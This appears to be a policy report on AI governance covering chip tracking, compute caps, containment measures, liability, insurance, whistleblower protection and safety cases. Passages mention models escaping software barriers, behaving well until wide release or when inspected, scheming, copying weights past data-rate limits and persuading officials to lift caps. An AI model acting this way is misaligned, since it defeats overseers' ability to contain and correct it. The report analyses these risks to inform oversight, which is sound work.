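*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five kinds of location check, and only physical inspections and "pings" met their standards for security and accuracy. In all of the more than 10 million scenarios simulated, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

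In a ping check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. However, a good enough hacker might steal the chip's secret key and answer from a different machine near the server. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

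The proposed US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

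The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the schedule can move the chips. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

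In July, lawmakers began trying to add this bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include them, according to Newsroom America. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip restrictions for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export checks could be a trial for verifying a future AI treaty, though it notes that the checks detect violations but don't by themselves stop them.

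### What nuclear inspectors can weigh

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the methods the International Atomic Energy Agency combines: accounts of nuclear material, site visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Inspectors measure the material at a plant and compare their measurements with the operator's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

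Inspectors can count chips too, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has stayed about the same for decades. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, and those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Uranium enriched to 90% is suspicious in itself because most power reactors use 3–5%, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

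Inspectors could tell those uses apart by measuring how much data passes between chips, since training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine measurements of power, heat and network traffic with cameras, inspectors and controls on the chips. If these couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This is the easiest way to verify a pause, because a chip without power can't run anything.

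Nuclear inspections can also miss a weapons programme if they cover only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites, while the agency was regularly inspecting the declared ones. The agency got broader powers in 1997 as a result.

### Cables, permissions and waiting periods

Once a model exists, a company can limit what the model can reach. A tester can check that the limit works by logging in as the AI agent and trying to connect to something forbidden. Anthropic could have found the open internet connection behind its hacking-test incidents this way. But software barriers can have flaws that a capable model finds before its overseers do, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped in July. A computer with no network connection is a stronger barrier, but an agent that can't reach anything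 isn't very useful.

A company can also limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights takes almost 12 days, and at a tenth of that speed, nearly four months. A guard can notice the copying just by counting the data that leaves. Compressing the weights would shorten the time, though, and the limit can't stop something as small as a password or an instruction to an accomplice.

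Staged release limits how many people can use a model at first. An auditor can verify the dates and the number of users, and even if nobody understands a flaw, it can harm only the users who have access. But someone has to judge how each stage went before moving to the next. If 3,000 independent sessions pass without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, provided someone would have noticed a failure. A model that behaved well until its wide release would pass every stage. A developer that publishes the weights can't go back to an earlier stage.

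### A fixed cap after three years

Better methods and data keep reducing the training compute developers need to reach the same ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year.

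If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap C permits after three years what would need C × g³ today. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Three-year gain | What the cap then permits, in today's terms | Compared with Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 8 × 10^25 | About a sixth |
| 2.7-fold | 20 | 2 × 10^26 | Two-fifths |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10^28 | 20 times |
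| 50-fold | 125,000 | 1.25 × 10^30 | 2,500 times |

Ho's central estimate implies that after about 20 months, a model trained under the cap could be as capable as one from today's largest known training run. To keep the permitted ability constant for three years, governments would have to lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100 chips could reach in three days. Inspectors would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container.

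These figures describe training compute. The price of using a model at a given level of ability is also falling, but partly because of cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running models, so the price drop can't be used to calculate how fast a training cap loses its effect.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that later developers catch up at a far higher rate. Ho warns that researchers have little data and that developers may train models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure progress.

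A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain at very small scale over the same period may have been only about 20-fold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to discover and test better methods.

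Developers also save compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the original training compute. A cap would prevent anyone from building larger teachers but wouldn't remove existing ones.

### Ability that arrives after training

Models can also improve after training if they use more compute on each answer, for example to reason for longer or try many solutions. Ansari estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses a lot of compute at run time. Neither the EU threshold nor the American order that once required reports above 10^26 accounted for this. Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on an existing model.

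One remedy is to count both training and run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms. But choosing the weights requires knowing how much each contributes to ability. Run-time compute also depends on how each user runs the model, so no developer could report a single number for it.

Whoever sets a threshold needs some knowledge of capability too. The technology lobby group CCIA called the EU's threshold outdated and wanted it raised (Euronews, 2025). Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to pick out the largest models, because the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, 2026). But if the purpose is to stop anyone building a particular ability, the threshold has to fall as better methods reduce the compute needed. The European Commission can revise the threshold without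 a full new law, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this arrangement as a model for other regulators.

A cautious government could cap compute well below the amount used by any model that has caused concern. It would then rely on what people have learned from older models and wouldn't have to predict the abilities of new ones. This is an advantage over testing each new model, but the margin of safety shrinks every year unless the government keeps lowering the cap.

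### The case for stopping before training

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the option of preventing dangerous models from being trained. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once it exists, nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would then have to watch even small clusters that could run it, perhaps indefinitely.

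If Barnett is right, a cap on training is the only limit described here that doesn't have to contain a system more capable than its overseers, because it prevents that system from being built. Permissions and staged release both start after the model is built, when it may already be able to get around them.

Barnett's plan would ban training above a set size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes the cap less effective. People could keep using existing models, on the grounds that these aren't catastrophically dangerous. That judgement depends on the same tests that may miss hidden abilities. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows which abilities a model will have before it is trained, or how much more hardware could spread before a cap became unenforceable, and therefore recommends acting early.

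The steps Barnett wants now, such as tracking chips and researching better monitors, would give governments the means to stop model training later, but wouldn't stop any training by themselves.

### Who guards the switch?

Even a cap that works without understanding the model needs people to enforce it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against limits and perhaps to use their own models to sway the public. If a model persuaded officials to lift a cap, accurate chip counts wouldn't help. A treaty could require several governments to agree before anyone lifted the cap. A model or company would then have to persuade more people, but a badly chosen cap would also be harder to correct.

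The equipment can fail too. Barnett says that chip monitors are still prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attacks by states. Models that find unknown software flaws make those attacks harder to withstand. Cutting power to the chips is much more secure than relying on a monitor, but it also ends every useful service the chips provide.

New training methods could weaken the cap without any attack. If developers can spread one training run across many small sites, each site might stay below the size that inspectors monitor. Governments could lower that size, but they would then have to inspect many more businesses and universities.

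### Crude, costly and open to abuse

Critics doubt that compute measures danger well enough to justify such controls. Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari discusses, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that a larger training run doesn't always produce a riskier model. A cap would block a large weather-prediction model while permitting a small model designed to help hackers. Officials could write exemptions, but that would again require judgement. Ansari would keep compute thresholds only as a first screen.

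The economic cost could be large because companies have invested in data centres expecting models to keep improving. The costs would also fall on people who have done nothing dangerous. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them remote access instead, which would make chips easier to track but leave small companies more dependent on the largest cloud providers.

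Some of the enforcement powers could be abused. Several of the treaty proposals include remote "kill switches" for chips. A government could also use these against a trade rival or a domestic critic, and a hacker could try to hijack them. To enforce restrictions on research, governments might track researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett accepts that enforcing an agreement might, in extreme cases, require military force. Supporters have to show that the danger justifies such powers, which is harder because a model's abilities are difficult to measure.

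None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is in force, and their study doesn't address how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, but thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept similar checks on AI today. Military data centres would be especially difficult to check, because a government would have to let a rival's inspectors in to prove it wasn't hiding chips there.

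## Can liability and insurance replace inspection?

Compute caps don't require officials to understand a model, but they also block harmless work. Economists suggest that a regulator who knows less than the firm can instead set payments and penalties so that the firm gains by acting on what it knows.

### Paying a company to be honest

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) worked out how to regulate a monopoly whose costs the regulator can't see. The firm reports its costs, and the regulator sets prices and subsidies by a formula that ensures the firm can't earn more by lying.

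Suppose a town buys water from the only local company. Each unit costs the company either $6 or $10 to supply, and only the company knows which. If the town pays $10 for each of 100 units, it is sure to get its water, but a low-cost company makes a profit of $400. Economists call this an information rent, because the company earns it only by knowing something the town doesn't. The town can cut the rent by offering a choice of two contracts.

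| Contract | Profit if a unit costs $6 | Profit if a unit costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units for $800 | $200 | −$200 |
| 50 units for $500 | $200 | $0 |

A high-cost company takes the smaller contract, because it would lose money on the larger one. A low-cost company would earn the same profit from either, so one extra dollar is enough to make it choose the larger. The rent falls from $400 to about $200, but the town gets only 50 units if the company's costs are high.

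The town never has to inspect the waterworks, but it must know the two possible costs and count the units. The method works only because the company knows its own costs.

Baron and Myerson also describe a simpler approach, in which the firm receives the whole benefit that society gets from its output and sets its own price. Liability applies the same idea to harm, because a developer that has to pay for all the damage its model does has a reason to take the precautions an informed regulator would have chosen. The table lists four ways to use a developer's knowledge.

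| Tool | What the regulator no longer has to work out | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Which precautions are adequate | Whether the model caused the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | How risky each developer is | How likely and how large a loss is |
| Whistleblower protection | Where to look for concealment | Whether something is wrong |
| Safety case | How to prove that a model is dangerous | Whether the developer's argument holds |

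### Making the developer pay

In a negligence case, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice courts compare the company with the best practice in its industry. If no developer knows how to detect a hidden goal, failing to detect one may not be negligent. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so the court doesn't have to assess its precautions.

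The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to frontier developers. It would cover harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property. A developer couldn't argue that its model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to customers. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. A court would therefore again have to decide what the developer could have predicted.

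Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, but someone would still have to trace the harm to the model. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Courts may also have to divide the blame. Colorado's 2026 law requires them to split fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

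The European Commission withdrew a directive on AI liability, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But the EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers software. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps a judge who can't follow the evidence, though some companies may pay for harm they didn't cause.

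### When the damage exceeds the company

If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes, as in this case.

Now suppose the developer could spend $30 million on a test with a 50% chance of exposing the danger in time to fix it.

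| Who pays | Expected cost | What the test saves | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company able to pay in full | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| A company worth $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| The same company with $20 billion of insurance | $40 million | $20 million | No |

The last row assumes that the insurer would lower its premium in line with the risk. Trout estimates that any company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, so insurance narrows the gap in this example but does not close it.

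In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion bill but that many AI start-ups couldn't. The leading start-ups have grown much larger since, but a high share price is a poor reserve for paying such a bill, because a disaster large enough to cause one might also make the shares collapse.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care about further harm, and proposes punitive damages as a remedy. A court could award them after a smaller accident that might have been far worse, while the company can still pay. But the court would then have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, which requires much of the understanding that strict liability was meant to make unnecessary.

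The government could also insure the risks that no private company will cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a mandatory fee. The fee would be based on a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. This resembles Baron and Myerson's approach, but experts who answer honestly can still all be wrong about the same model.

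### What the company can't find out

Liability applies to companies, not models, so it changes what a model does only if the developer can find the danger and do something about it.

In the example, a company able to pay damages in full would buy the $30 million test. If models improve until the same test has only a 10% chance of exposing the danger, running it would save the company an average of $10 million. Even that company would then have no financial reason to run the test, although its assets and the law haven't changed.

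Someone also has to estimate the 0.1%. A developer whose tests miss the danger might put the chance at 0.001% and calculate an expected cost of only $1 million. Trout adds that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk.

A developer can respond to liability without finding the fault, by delaying a release, limiting access or training a smaller model. It can also pay for research into better tests, but competitors benefit from that research without paying for it. A strong supporter of liability concedes in an Institute for Law & AI post that liability alone won't solve this problem.

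Liability should therefore work best for dangers that a company knows about or could cheaply discover, such as the internet connection left open in Anthropic's hacking tests.

### Does it deter or only compensate?

The evidence that liability makes companies safer is mixed. Trout's review of the economics finds that it sometimes has little effect on product safety, partly because customers avoid products with a bad reputation. Liability should matter more for harm to bystanders, who can't take their business elsewhere. This favours liability for frontier AI, because its worst risks fall largely on bystanders. Trout also cites a study of oil and gas drillers in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

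The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off, because many already have health insurance and would pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices. This objection is reasonable for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because Trout expects existing policies to exclude many of the losses.

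### Lawsuits instead of rules

By October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubted existing American law covers AI agents that act against instructions.

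Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
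- The AI LEAD Act would allow claims for defective design and failure to warn, among others. A company that deploys a model could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025)).
- A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would combine negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and override state AI regulation (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

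Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also discussed combining a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The blocking power would complement the duty of care well, because a lawsuit comes too late for a harm that no company could pay for. But a duty of care would bring back the question of what a careful developer would have done.

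### Pricing a risk without a history

A company has little reason to buy liability insurance if it can't lose a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this point in comments on California's plans. Where liability exists, compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for risk every year instead of only after a disaster. An insurer can do part of a regulator's job by charging safer developers less, but it must be able to tell which developers are safer.

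Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can replace inspection, because insurers struggled with cybersecurity. Companies hid incidents, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details, and they set most premiums by revenue or industry, so companies with better security got little or no discount. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers that insurers supplied also kept investigators' findings off the record, which reduced clients' liability without reducing the danger.

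Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections, such as requiring more than a password to log in. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also argues that insurers can make good estimates despite a lack of history. In the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious nuclear incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. Their estimate proved roughly right, while a government report had put the chance at one in 20,000.

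Nuclear power shows that insurers can price a new danger, but a reactor doesn't behave differently when an inspector arrives, as an AI model might. Trout suggests that insurers use red-teaming to assess models, but they would then have the same difficulty as any other red team in interpreting a failed attack. Trout also says that AI involves less of an intelligent adversary than cybercrime does, but concedes that this holds only where models "aren't scheming against their creators".

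Insurers also rely on losses being independent. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1% annual chance of a claim, an insurer can plan for about ten a year. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then face 1,000 claims at once.

Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced an optional exclusion for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies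 Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to fill the gap in insurance cover. But Trout reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced.

Trout would prefer AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each company would then have a financial reason to check the others, and the inspectors would know as much about frontier models as anyone. That would solve the shortage of expertise, but it wouldn't help if all the companies misjudged a model. Trout would also bar large companies from meeting an insurance requirement by insuring through their own subsidiaries, which have little independence.

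### Employees who already know

If an employee of the water company told the town that each unit cost $6, the town could pay $600 and the information rent would disappear. Whistleblower laws protect people who pass on this kind of knowledge.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law to protect people who report serious dangers from AI. EU whistleblower rules extend to breaches of the AI Act.

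These protections help a regulator who doesn't know where to look discover what a company is hiding, such as a test result that managers ignored. They don't help with a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. The regulator also has to decide whether a warning is right, which may be difficult if the employee and the company's other experts disagree about what a model is doing.

### Who has to prove it?

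Testing by a regulator usually favours release, because a model goes on sale unless someone finds a problem. A law could reverse this by requiring the developer to submit a safety case and wait for approval. Britain took this approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

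Under this approach, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous counts against release, so the regulator doesn't have to discover the danger. But the regulator still has to judge the argument for release, and an argument based only on the model's behaviour assumes that the model cooperated.

Reviewers who are less capable than the model can still find serious faults by reading carefully, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. People can also miss faults in much simpler systems. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades.

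A developer can also revise a rejected case and try again. If reviewers wrongly accept a flawed case 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the case has about a 67% chance of approval within five attempts. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping every rejected version and requiring the developer to show what has changed in the model, not just in the argument.
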